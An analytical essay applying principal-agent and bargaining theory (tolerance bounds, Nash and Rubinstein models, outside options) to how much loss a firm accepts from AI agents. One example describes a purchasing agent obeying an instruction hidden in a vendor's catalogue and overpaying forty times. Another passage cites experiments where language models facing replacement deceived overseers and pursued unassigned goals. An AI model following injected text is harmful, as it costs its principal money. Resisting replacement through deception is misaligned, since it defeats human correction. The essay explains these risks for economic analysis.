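# Outside options as the limit on the agency loss a principal accepts from AI agents

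## How much agency loss will a principal accept before it stops using AI agents?

A principal is a person or organisation that hands work to someone else, and an agent does that work with some freedom to decide how. For example, shareholders are principals and their company's managers are agents, and a house seller is the principal when an estate agent handles the sale. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and often has other aims, so the principal tends to get less than the work could have yielded. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors would never watch over other people's money as carefully as partners watch over their own. Economists now study this problem in principal-agent theory.

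AI agents are software systems, currently mostly built around large language models, that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. They browse the web, write and run code, place orders and deal with customers. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that principal-agent theory fits them well, as does the common-law doctrine of agency, the judge-made rules on what one party may do in another's name.

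A principal that delegates work to AI agents may get less than the agents could have delivered and still be right to keep using them, because the alternative may be worse. It will keep using them as long as this agency loss is no larger than the advantage the agents would have over its next best option if there were no loss, plus the cost of switching. So the more AI agents outperform people, the more a principal can lose through them and still have reason to continue.

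### What counts as agency loss

Most later work starts from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which tried to explain companies' mix of ownership and debt. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal has an agent perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. It divides the cost of this relationship into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, including through observation, budget limits and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends or gives up to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things. The residual loss is the money value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

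Suppose an insurer's claims department is worth 10 million dollars a year, after salaries, when people run it. If AI agents ran it and did exactly what the insurer wanted, perhaps settling claims in minutes and catching more fraud, it would be worth 15 million a year after paying for the agents. Real agents fall short of that. The insurer spends 0.6 million on staff who reread a sample of decisions. The agents may not pay large claims without a human signature, and the resulting delays cost another 0.4 million. The agents still overpay some claims and refuse some valid ones, which costs 1.5 million. The insurer receives 12.5 million, and its agency loss is 2.5 million.

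Agency loss, L, is thus the value a faithful agent would have delivered minus the value the principal receives. It includes the cost of the checking staff, because a faithful agent would need no checking. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the gap between the outcome the principal intends and the outcome it gets, which is close to Jensen and Meckling's residual loss. The wider definition is the right one for deciding whether to keep using the agents, since the insurer pays for both its checking staff and its agents' mistakes.

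Part of the loss may go to the agent as a gain, which economists call agency rent. The rest is waste, which benefits nobody. The economist Robin Hanson makes the same distinction in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). An agent can earn rent when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does, but the principal can get less of what it wants even when the agent earns no rent.

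A principal's loss can be mostly waste or can go entirely to the agent, as an example from Rauba and colleagues shows. An employer cannot see whether a miner works hard. A good result brings 2,000 dollars and a poor one 500, and hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the employer expects 1,000 dollars instead of 1,500. Most of the 500-dollar loss is waste, because the miner gains only an easier day. If the employer instead promises a 100-dollar bonus for a good result, the miner works hard and the employer expects about 1,433 dollars. The remaining loss of about 67 dollars goes to the miner, partly as compensation for his effort and partly as rent.

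So hidden effort does not by itself produce a rent. Carlier and Davidson's essay *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* originally stated that agents will inevitably extract some rent. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that in a model where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agent can end up with no rent even if monitoring is imperfect. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and changed "will" to "could". How much of the agency loss is rent matters a good deal to anyone who worries about AI systems accumulating resources, but not to the insurer, whose decision depends on the total loss.

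### Loss without a wage

The textbook agent is a manager who would rather have leisure or a bigger office than work for the owners. An AI agent draws no salary, signs no contract, and may have no interests at all. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that agency loss still arises because nobody can write down an objective completely, the agent acts on inputs the principal never sees, and the principal sees results but not the steps that led to them.

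In one example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that vendor forty times, at 20 per cent above the market price, before anyone carries out the monthly review. If every order runs to the cap, the manufacturer overpays by about 333,000 rupees. The rent, if it can be called that, goes to the vendor, and the agent gains nothing.

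Rauba and colleagues take a more pessimistic view of AI agents. They cite experiments in which language models faced with replacement pursued goals that nobody had given them and deceived their overseers. On this view, an AI agent can collect a rent in something like the ordinary sense, though not in wages. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the natural counterpart to wages is computing power that the agent diverts to its own purposes. Whichever view of AI agents is right, the principal still has a loss to weigh and weighs it in the same way.

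Where the agent has no interests, paying it for performance is useless, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe. That leaves checking its work and limiting what it can do, and both cost money. They write the trade-off as a formula for the expected cost per action when a share *a* of the agent's actions goes through without human review:

$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + h\,a(1+\beta a)$$

Here $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ measures how far unreviewed errors feed further errors. The first term falls as the principal reviews less, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of unreviewed actions that minimizes the total, $a^* = (c_r - h)/(2\beta h)$, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 1.5, the principal should leave about 8 per cent of actions unreviewed if $h$ is 0.8 of $c_r$, and about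 78 per cent if $h$ is 0.3 of $c_r$. Nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, but the argument here depends only on the general shape of the loss. A sensible principal does not drive the loss to zero, even when it could review everything, because past some point review costs more than the errors it catches. The L in the decision to stay or leave is the loss that remains after the principal has chosen its checks as well as it can.

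### The fallback

The insurer may object to a loss of 2.5 million dollars, but whether it has reason to stop using AI agents depends on its alternatives.

A party's outside option, or fallback, is the best it can get by walking away. A participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires an arrangement to give a party at least that much, since otherwise the party would leave. Most of the literature applies the constraint to the agent. In a typical example, *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) gives the agent a menu of outside options and requires that every type of agent expect at least as much from the arrangement as from its favourite option on the menu. A human claims handler has such a menu, since she can take a job with a competitor or retire. An AI agent ordinarily cannot quit, so with AI agents the participation constraint that matters is the principal's.

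The same rule appears in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models individual workers choosing whether to delegate their tasks to an AI system. Workers who would be no better off on balance by delegating keep doing the work themselves.

A principal leaves by withdrawing the agent's authority to act for it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal, who gives the agent a mandate and can revoke it, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The two are often different parties. If the insurer rents its agents from a software company, it can take its claims back tomorrow while the software company goes on running the same agents for everyone else. The participation constraint concerns the principal's power to revoke the mandate.

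The insurer's best alternative to its AI agents may be another firm's AI agents, rather than the department of people that the simplest version of the argument assumes. The fallback is then worth more, and the insurer will tolerate less agency loss. Suppose a rival system would deliver 14 million dollars a year after its own agency loss, and switching would cost 0.5 million a year. Staying with the present agents then makes sense only if their agency loss is no more than 1.5 million a year. Jensen and Meckling argued similarly that competition from other managers limits how far any one manager can stray from the owners' interests, and that the divergence grows with the cost of replacing the manager. They added that owners can also fall back on selling the firm.

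The outside option is what a party gets once it has left the negotiation for good. It is easy to confuse with the disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets while the two sides have not yet agreed but can still negotiate, such as a striking worker's strike pay.

### Deriving the bound

Four quantities suffice, all of them in dollars per year.

- A, the AI-run value, is what the principal would get from faithful AI agents, after paying for them.
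- H, the human-run value, is what it would get from the same activity run by people without AI agents.
- E, the exit cost, is what it costs to leave the AI-run arrangement: hiring and training, new software, the mistakes of the first months.
- L is the agency loss.

If the principal stays, it receives $A - L$. If it leaves, it receives $H - E$. It stays as long as the first is at least as large as the second:

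$$A - L \ge H - E$$

Moving L to one side and everything else to the other gives

$$L \le A - H + E$$

The right-hand side is the tolerance bound, the largest agency loss at which the principal still stays. At exactly that loss it is indifferent.

The insurer would get 15 million dollars a year from AI agents if there were no agency loss (A) and 10 million from people (H). With no exit cost, the most agency loss it will accept is 5 million a year, or one third of A. Its actual loss is half that, 2.5 million. If the loss rose to 6 million, the insurer would get only 9 million from its agents and would switch to people.

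If leaving now costs the insurer 2 million a year, the bound rises to 7 million. At a loss of 6 million, the insurer stays because it receives 9 million with the agents and would receive only 8 million by leaving. The bound rises only because of the cost of leaving, since the agents and the people perform as they did before.

Most exit costs occur once, but the formula uses a yearly figure. If leaving costs the principal a single sum $E_0$ and it discounts the future at a rate $r$ per year, then $E_0$ is equivalent to paying $rE_0$ every year for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the insurer's 2 million a year corresponds to a single bill of 20 million for rebuilding its human department. A principal with a shorter horizon would spread the bill over fewer years, which raises the yearly figure and loosens the bound.

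Under the inequality, leaving is also all or nothing, but principals can often leave in part. Suppose the insurer's AI-run value is 10 million dollars from motor claims and 5 million from injury claims, and people would produce 6 million and 4 million respectively. The agents lose 2.5 million on motor claims and 2 million on injury claims. The total loss of 4.5 million is within the overall bound of 5 million, so an insurer that looked only at the whole department would change nothing. But the bound for injury claims alone is 1 million, and the loss there is 2 million. If the insurer takes back injury claims and leaves motor claims with the agents, it receives 11.5 million instead of 10.5 million. The bound therefore applies to each piece of work the principal can separate, and a principal that can separate more pieces will tolerate less agency loss.

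Splitting work between people and machines creates friction. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this friction as growing with the square of the share of the work that a worker delegates, with a coefficient $\delta$. A worker whose surplus from delegation is zero or less delegates nothing, one with a surplus between zero and $2\delta$ delegates part of the work, and one with a surplus of $2\delta$ or more delegates all of it. The friction makes the change from no delegation to full delegation gradual, but it doesn't change the surplus at which delegation begins.

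### The ratio form, and what grows

How the bound behaves as AI improves is easier to see as a share. Write $g$ for the productivity gap, the ratio $A/H$, so that $g = 2$ means AI-run work is worth twice human-run work. Dividing the inequality by A gives

$$\frac{L}{A} \le 1 - \frac{1}{g} + \frac{E}{A}$$

and with no exit cost the largest share of AI-run value that the principal will give up is $1 - 1/g$. If AI agents are no better than people, $g$ is 1 and the principal tolerates no loss at all. For the insurer $g$ is 1.5 and the share is one third.

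The table holds the human-run value at 10 million dollars a year and the exit cost at zero, and lets the AI-run value grow.

| AI-run value (A), $ million | Gap (g) | Largest loss accepted, $ million | As a share of A | Insurer's payoff at that loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 1 | 9% | 10 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 33% | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
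| 1,000 | 100 | 990 | 99% | 10 |

The absolute loss in the third column has no ceiling, because each extra dollar of AI-run value raises the bound by a dollar while the human-run value stays the same. An insurer whose claims agents could deliver 100 million dollars a year would keep using them while losing 90 million of that, which is nine times what the department was worth when people ran it.

The share, by contrast, climbs quickly at first (17 percentage points between a gap of 1.5 and a gap of 2) and then flattens out. With no exit cost it never reaches 100 per cent, because a principal that lost everything would be better off with people. If the exit cost were greater than the human-run value, the share could pass 100 per cent, and the principal would keep an arrangement with negative value because leaving would be worse.

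The last column is the same in every row because a principal that knows L would leave before accepting less than its fallback, $H - E$. The insurer is therefore sure of 10 million dollars a year (8 million if leaving costs it 2 million), whether its agents could deliver 15 million or a billion, but it isn't guaranteed any of the value above that. This protection can fail if the principal underestimates the loss. If the agents could deliver 15 million, an insurer that estimates its loss at 3 million when it is really 8 million will stay and receive 7 million.

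### A limit, not a forecast

Nothing so far suggests that the insurer with the 100-million-dollar department would actually lose 90 million. The bound is like the highest price a buyer would pay for a house. It rules out sales above that price, but the house may well sell for much less. Bargaining between a principal and whoever controls its agents may likewise end with a loss far below the bound.

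The loss that occurs depends on other factors. Jensen and Meckling listed several for human managers: their tastes, how easily they can act on them, how hard it is to measure their performance, what it costs to write and enforce rules for them, and what it costs to replace them. Of these, only the replacement cost also appears in the tolerance bound, as the exit cost.

A calculation from Darapaneni and colleagues helps show that the loss a principal would accept is separate from the loss it actually bears. AI agents often pass work to other AI agents, and each handover may lose a little of what the principal meant. If each one loses 3 per cent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 per cent of the original intent and a chain of ten about 26 per cent. The 3 per cent is illustrative, and treating lost intent as lost value in the same proportion is a further assumption. Under these assumptions,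 an insurer with a gap of 1.5, which tolerates a loss of one third, would accept a chain of up to thirteen agents. With a gap of 10, it would accept up to seventy-five. If the work needs a chain of five, the insurer loses about 14 per cent in either case.

A positive agency loss, even a large one, does not show that the principal has made a mistake. Jensen and Meckling objected to critics who compared companies run by hired managers with an ideal in which managers obey at no cost. They wrote that one might as well call the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce and not free. Owners accept agency costs only where the benefits outweigh them, and the proper comparison is with arrangements that are actually available. Jensen and Meckling were also puzzled that millions of people hand much of their wealth to managers who care little about them. The participation constraint suggests that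 investors do this because they can lose a good deal to managers and still do better than by running the businesses themselves. By the same reasoning, the insurer would keep its AI agents even at an agency loss of 4.9 million dollars a year, which would take away nearly all the benefit of having them.

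## How do bargaining models divide the gain, and when does the fallback matter?

An insurer that would tolerate losing 4.9 million dollars a year through its AI agents would still much rather lose 1 million. Suppose it rents the agents from a software company, and the two negotiate over what the company may take beyond the price already counted in the AI-run value. The company might want the agents to steer customers towards its other products, or to spend some of the computing power the insurer pays for on the company's own projects. Economists have two standard models of how such a negotiation ends, which differ in how much the insurer's fallback helps it.

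The insurer and the company divide the AI-run value of 15 million dollars a year. If they part, the insurer falls back on the 10 million from its human-staffed department and the company gets nothing, so the company can take at most 5 million, which is the tolerance bound.

### Nash's solution

Economists long attributed the outcome of a negotiation to a vague "bargaining ability", according to the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). In 1950 John Nash instead assumed that both parties are rational and equally skilled, and he listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet. No other deal should make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical shares. Measuring one party's gains in different units should not change the deal, and neither should removing possible deals that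 the parties would not have chosen anyway. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its disagreement payoff.

Later economists dropped the condition about identical positions and gave each party a weight for its bargaining power. If the principal's weight is $b$, the other side's is $1-b$, and the principal's disagreement payoff is H, the principal's payoff $x$ maximises

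$$(x-H)^{b}\,(A-x)^{1-b}$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives $b/(x-H) = (1-b)/(A-x)$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = H + b\,(A-H)$$

The principal gets its fallback $H$ plus a share $b$ of the gain $A-H$ from using AI agents, so its loss is $(1-b)(A-H)$. With equal bargaining power, the insurer gets 12.5 million dollars and loses 2.5 million. If leaving would cost it 2 million a year, its fallback is 8 million, so it gets 11.5 million and loses 3.5 million.

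Under this formula, a better fallback always helps the insurer. If the insurer and the software company have equal bargaining power, each extra dollar the human department could produce gets the insurer another 50 cents from the software company, no matter how much more the AI agents produce. Even if the agents were worth ten times as much as the old department, the insurer would still gain by keeping that department in good shape, purely as leverage in negotiations.

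### An exchange of offers

Nash's solution leaves out how the parties reach their deal. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) modelled the parties as taking turns to make offers, which the other side can accept or answer with a counter-offer. Each party prefers an early deal to a late one. He looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party would gain by abandoning at any point in the talks. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out.

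Shorter games show how the argument works. *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory (Osborne, 2018), shows that if one party makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse, the proposer gets everything. The responder gets nothing by refusing, so it accepts even an offer of nothing. If the responder can make one counter-offer before the talks end, and a later deal is worth as much as an earlier one, the responder gets everything because it makes the last offer. If a deal one round later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the same deal today, the first party has to offer the responder $\delta$ of the total, and keeps $1-\delta$.

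With no last round, the two parties' positions are the same except that one of them speaks first. Let M be the share that a party gets when it is its turn to propose. Its opponent could refuse, wait a round and get M as the new proposer, which is worth $\delta M$ now. The proposer therefore offers exactly $\delta M$ and keeps the rest, so $M = 1 - \delta M$, or

$$M = \frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent and the responder 47 per cent. As the parties make offers faster, they lose less by waiting a round, so $\delta$ approaches 1 and the shares approach one half each. Rubinstein showed that, under broad assumptions about the parties' impatience, this type of game has only one equilibrium, in which the parties agree at once.

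So far neither party can go elsewhere. Now suppose the insurer can leave for its department of people right after refusing an offer. Leaving would give it 10 million and an equal split of 15 million only 7.5 million, so the software company has to offer 10 million but need not offer more. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and the insurer turns down 10 million to make a counter-offer, it can keep 10.5 million, because the company will accept 4.5 million instead of waiting another round for 5 million. But 10.5 million a round later is worth only 9.45 million now, so the insurer does better to accept the 10 million.

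If the agents could deliver 100 million dollars a year, the insurer's half would be 50 million. The insurer could threaten to go back to people unless the company gave it 55 million, but the company would have no reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would leave the insurer with 10 million instead of 50 million. The insurer would get the same 50 million even if it had no people to go back to.

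Economists call this the outside option principle. A fallback affects the deal only if it is worth more than what its holder would get by bargaining without it, and then the holder gets exactly the value of the fallback. With equal patience and fast offers, the principal's payoff is the larger of half the total and its fallback:

$$x = \max\!\left(\frac{A}{2},\, H\right)$$

An exit cost lowers the fallback here too. If leaving costs the insurer 2 million dollars a year, it gets 8 million from agents that could deliver 15 million, an agency loss of 7 million.

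### The two models side by side

The table gives the share of the AI-run value that the principal loses under each model. The figures assume zero exit cost, a fallback of zero for the other side, equal power in Nash's solution, and equal patience for the outside option principle.

| Gap (g = A/H) | Tolerance bound | Loss with an equal Nash split | Loss under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
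| 1.1 | 9% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% | 50% |

The outside option principle is worse for the principal at every gap. Up to a gap of 2, the principal gets only the value of its fallback, and the other side gets the whole advantage of using AI agents. Half of the total would be worth less to the principal than its fallback, so the other side only has to match the fallback to keep the principal. This is surprising, because the principal's fallback is strongest compared with what is at stake when the gap is small.

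Above a gap of 2, the principal's loss under the outside option principle stays at half of the AI-run value, while the tolerance bound keeps rising. The Nash loss also approaches half as the gap grows. If an insurer's department is worth 10 million dollars run by people and a billion run by agents, the insurer would get 505 million under the Nash split and 500 million under the outside option principle. Either way, it would lose about half a billion dollars and still get about fifty times what it would with people.

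The loss reaches the bound at every gap only if the other side holds all the bargaining power, which in Nash's formula means $b$ is zero. In a model with explicit offers, this happens when the software company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, for example if it rents out its agents on standard terms and refuses to discuss them. An insurer that could make that offer itself would lose nothing, even at a gap of 100, so the size of the gap does not determine who gets the gain.

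A patient opponent can also push the loss towards the bound. The formulas in the survey by Binmore and colleagues imply that, when offers come quickly, a party's share of the total is the other party's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the insurer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and the software company at 5 per cent, the insurer's share falls from a half to a third. Its fallback then matters up to a gap of 3, and above that the insurer loses two thirds of the AI-run value. If the company didn't mind waiting at all, the insurer would get only its fallback at any gap.

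In one legal case, a miner had promised to put the topsoil back on a farmer's land, which would cost 30,000 dollars but be worth only 8,000 to the farmer. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, asks what the miner would pay the farmer to drop the demand if a court ordered the work. An equal Nash split of the 22,000 dollars saved by not doing the work would give the farmer 19,000. Wickelgren argues that the farmer would get only 8,000, because once the miner offers that, the farmer gains nothing by insisting on the work, and the miner, who pays nothing while they negotiate, is in no hurry.

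This assumes that each side knows the other's fallback. As Wickelgren notes, a party that doesn't know it may offer more than the minimum to reduce the risk of a refusal. A software company that thinks the insurer's department is worth between 8 and 12 million dollars would probably not offer exactly 10 million. An insurer therefore has some reason to be vague about how well its people would do.

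But hidden information does not always help the party with the fallback. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, finds that a seller who can stop bargaining and sell on the open market may end up with less than a seller who can't. This can happen when buyers delay strategically, because the seller's option to leave limits how much a buyer who places a low value on the good can delay.

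### When a fallback is a disagreement payoff

Nash's formula treats the insurer's 10 million dollars as a disagreement payoff, while the model with offers treats it as an outside option. The right treatment depends on whether the insurer can earn the money while the talks continue.

An insurer that has not yet adopted AI agents goes on settling claims and earning 10 million dollars a year while its managers negotiate, so the equal Nash split is the better model and the insurer can expect 12.5 million. Once it has adopted the agents and dismissed its claims staff, it can get the 10 million only by ending the deal, so the outside option principle is the better model if the parties reopen the terms. The insurer can then expect 10 million even if it could rebuild the department overnight at no cost, and 8 million if rebuilding costs 2 million a year. It should therefore settle the terms before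 it dismisses anyone, and for as long a period as it can.

This reasoning assumes that the parties want a quick deal because delay costs them money. They might instead fear that something beyond their control, such as the software company's bankruptcy, will end the talks. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that both kinds of pressure lead to Nash's solution in the limit, but with different disagreement payoffs. These are what the parties get during the delay in the first case and what they get after the talks collapse in the second. In the second case, an insurer that has dismissed its staff would be back at 12.5 million dollars, because its disagreement payoff would be the 10 million it could earn after a collapse.

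### How firm is the principle?

The outside option principle depends on who can leave and when. In the standard version, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so its opponent always has one more chance to keep it. If a party can also leave when the other side refuses its own offer, it can present any offer as final. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) surveys models with different exit rules and finds that this change produces many equilibria. In some of them the other side believes the threat to leave and gives way, and in others it doesn't. If both parties can leave after any refusal, even a fallback worth nothing can change the outcome. The survey by Binmore and colleagues attributes such an exit rule to markets where traders make quick, binding deals by telephone. Renting AI agents online may be more like trading in such a market than negotiating face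 to face.

The principle also takes the fallback's value as fixed. If the insurer's best alternative is another company's AI agents, that company will want its own share, so the insurer would have to bargain for its fallback too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study this situation with one seller and two possible buyers, who value the good at $h$ and a smaller amount $l$. In each round the seller picks a buyer to negotiate with, and one of that pair is chosen at random to make the offer. The insurer is in the seller's position, because it needs a deal with one of two companies. Leaving its people aside for now, we can suppose that one company's agents could deliver 15 million dollars a year and the other's 14 million.

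If all parties ignore what happened in earlier rounds, the outside option principle holds. The insurer makes its deal with the better company and gets the larger of $h/2$ and $l$, here 14 million. If their behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, Abreu and Manea find that, for very patient parties, the equilibrium price can be anything from $h/2$ to $h$, but nothing outside that range. The insurer might then get as little as 7.5 million or as much as the full 15 million.

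Prices below $l$ arise when the seller, after failing to agree with one buyer, almost always returns to the same buyer, so the other buyer puts little pressure on the price. Prices above $l$ arise when the better buyer expects that refusing a high price will lead the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the other buyer, and so pays the high price to avoid the delay. Abreu and Manea show that excluding both patterns restores the principle, even if the parties still take some account of the past. They regard both exclusions as plausible but leave it to researchers to judge whether they suit each application. If the buyer is chosen at random in every round, the range of prices narrows but still extends above and below $l$ when $l$ is between half of $h$ and $h$.

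So a rival with nearly equal agents does not guarantee the insurer nearly all of the value. If the insurer returns to its present supplier after every failed negotiation, it could end up with little more than half. Its human staff protect it better in this respect, because it can get the 10 million from them without bargaining with another company, and it would never accept less than that.

Another exception can arise when a fallback is almost as good as agreement. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, finds equilibria in which a party with an outside option gets significantly less than it would have got without one. For this to happen here, the software company would also need a good fallback, such as other customers who would take the same agents immediately. With the company's fallback at zero, the insurer can always secure its 10 million by leaving.

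### What people do

The two models make different, testable predictions about how much more a party gets when its fallback improves by a dollar. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution predicts 50 cents. The outside option principle predicts no increase while the fallback is worth less than half the total, and a full dollar once it is worth more. If two people are dividing $10 and one of them can leave and collect $2 elsewhere, an equal Nash split gives that person $6 and the outside option principle gives $5. If the person could collect $6 elsewhere, the predictions would be $8 and $6.

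*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested these predictions in laboratory bargaining sessions with students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory. One prediction followed the usual practice of treating an outside option as a disagreement payoff and splitting the difference. The other came from analysing the bargaining as a strategic game. The strategic prediction did much better, since the option had little effect unless its holder would otherwise have left.

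The result is weaker evidence for strategic reasoning than it looks, because people who care about fairness would also naturally divide equally unless somebody would walk out. Wickelgren points out that the outside option principle generally gives a more equal division than Nash's solution. The students may have been trying to be fair, which a software company negotiating with an insurer might not do. If fairness explains the equal division in the laboratory, a company that could wait longer might push for more than half.

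Wages offer a test with higher stakes. An employee's fallback includes unemployment benefit, so more generous benefits should raise wages if employers and employees bargain as Nash's solution describes. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) uses four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria, which changed this fallback for people who already had jobs. The standard Nash model predicts that a dollar of extra benefit raises wages by 24 to 48 cents. Jäger and colleagues estimate a rise of less than one cent and can rule out a rise of more than three cents. They find the same among low-wage workers, workers likely to face long unemployment, people changing jobs and the recently unemployed.

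This is hard to reconcile with Nash's solution if unemployment benefit belongs in the disagreement payoff. It fits the outside option principle, since most employees are much better off in their jobs than unemployed and can't credibly threaten to quit for benefits. But it would fit equally well if employers set wages without negotiating, and Jäger and colleagues conclude only that the evidence favours models in which the value of unemployment has little effect on wages. The study also doesn't test the other half of the principle, that a fallback better than the present deal raises the deal dollar for dollar.

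If the Austrian pattern carries over to AI agents, an insurer with a gap of 10 would get no better terms by raising the value of its human department from 10 to 12 million dollars a year. The department would still protect the insurer if the agents turned out much worse than expected. An insurer with a gap of 1.5 is in a different position because its fallback is already worth more than half the total, which was probably not true for the Austrian workers.

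### Do AI agents bargain at all?

The models describe two parties that know what they want, can refuse an offer, and lose something by waiting. A software company fits this description, but the purchasing agent that obeyed an instruction in a vendor's catalogue does not. The agent made no offer, had no fallback or reason to hurry, and placed forty overpriced orders before the manufacturer could refuse an offer. An AI system with goals of its own might bargain for itself, as in Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AI, but it would need something it could credibly withhold. As long as the software company can shut the agents down, it is the more natural party to the negotiation.

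In the models, the other side also gains whatever the principal loses, but much agency loss is waste. Some kinds of waste do not change how much the principal loses. Suppose that each dollar the software company takes costs the insurer two dollars, because some customers get annoyed and leave when the agents steer them towards the company's products. With equal bargaining power in Nash's solution, the insurer still gets 12.5 million dollars and loses 2.5 million, because halving the company's gain from every possible deal does not change which deal maximises the product of the two gains. The company now gains only 1.25 million.

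Waste is different when it occurs regardless of what the parties agree, because it leaves them less to divide. If agents could deliver 100 million dollars a year but lose 20 million of it through mistakes, and people would produce 10 million, the outside option principle gives the insurer half of the remaining 80 million. The insurer gets 40 million, so its agency loss is 60 per cent. The 50 per cent ceiling in the table applies only to what the other side takes in bargaining. Mistakes and the cost of checking add to the loss, and only the tolerance bound, here 90 per cent, limits the total.

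An AI agent can leave the principal with a take-it-or-leave-it choice even when nobody bargains. If the insurer can neither correct the agent's behaviour nor buy a better agent, it must accept the agent as it is or do without. A software company making a final offer would try to take the whole 5 million dollars that the insurer is prepared to lose, but nobody sets the cost of an agent's mistakes to match that limit. The mistakes might cost half a million dollars a year or 8 million, and an insurer that knew they cost 8 million would leave. The cost depends on what the agent does unseen and how well the insurer can check it. A better or worse fallback affects the cost only if it changes how hard the insurer checks.

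## Does a larger gap raise the loss that occurs, or only the limit?

If better agents raise the value of the insurer's AI-run operations from 15 million dollars a year to 100 million, while its people could still produce 10 million, the tolerance bound rises from 5 million to 90 million. The loss might stay at 2.5 million, grow in proportion to the value, or rise to the bound. Which happens depends on why the agents fall short.

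### When the loss stays the same

Suppose an AI agent investigates a disputed claim for the insurer. A thorough investigation succeeds with probability 0.9 and a cursory one with probability 0.5, but the insurer sees only whether the investigation succeeded. Being thorough costs the agent 1 unit, say 1,000 dollars' worth of computing power that it could use for something else. The insurer can reward the agent for success, perhaps with more computing power, but cannot fine it for failure, because the agent owns nothing.

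If the reward is $w$, the agent expects $0.9w - 1$ from a thorough investigation and $0.5w$ from a cursory one. It is thorough only if

$$0.9w - 1 \ge 0.5w$$

so the reward must be at least 2.5. The insurer then pays 2.25 on average, of which 1 covers the cost of being thorough and 1.25 is rent.

The value of success does not appear in this calculation, so the insurer loses 1.25 whether success is worth 10 or 1,000. If success is worth 10, a faithful agent would deliver 8 after its costs and the insurer gets 6.75, a loss of about 16 per cent. If success is worth 1,000, the figures are 899 and 897.75, a loss of about 0.1 per cent. The amount lost depends on how much the agent saves by cutting corners and how well the outcome reveals that it did.

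The insurer will not always pay for a thorough investigation. If success is worth only 4, a thorough investigation adds 1.6 to the expected value and costs 1, so it is worth doing. But getting one would require the insurer to pay 2.25, so the insurer settles for a cursory investigation and loses 0.6. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between the total value and the principal's share of it. In this example, the loss grows with the value of success until success is worth about 5.6, then stops growing.

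The rent also depends on the ban on fines. If the insurer could pay 1.25 for success and collect 1.25 for failure, the agent would still be thorough and would only break even. A software company with enough money to pay the fine could sign such a contract. So the insurer may lose less by making the company answerable for results than by trying to reward the agent.

### When it grows with the value

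If being thorough always costs a tenth of what success is worth, the cost rises from 1 to 100 as the value of success rises from 10 to 1,000. The reward has to rise with it, and the rent goes from 1.25 to 125. The insurer loses 16 per cent at both values. The cost could rise like this if larger claims take more work, or if claimants with more at stake offer the agent more to look away.

The loss also grows if the agents do more work of the same kind. If they handle a hundred claims worth 10 each, with a separate reward for each, the rent is 1.25 per claim, or 125 in total. So the loss rises with the number of tasks when that is what widens the gap, whereas a higher value per success can widen the gap and leave the loss unchanged.

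Hanson conjectured in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency losses and rents are roughly proportional to the value of the activity, so doubling the activity and its value would about double both the principal's loss and the agents' gain. He presented this as easy to believe but did not derive it. Under his conjecture, an insurer that loses 2.5 million of 15 million would lose about 17 million of 100 million. It would keep five sixths of the value however good the agents became, and its outside option would limit the loss only at gaps below 1.2. An equal bargaining split also makes the loss nearly proportional to value at large gaps, but the loss is about half of the value instead of a sixth.

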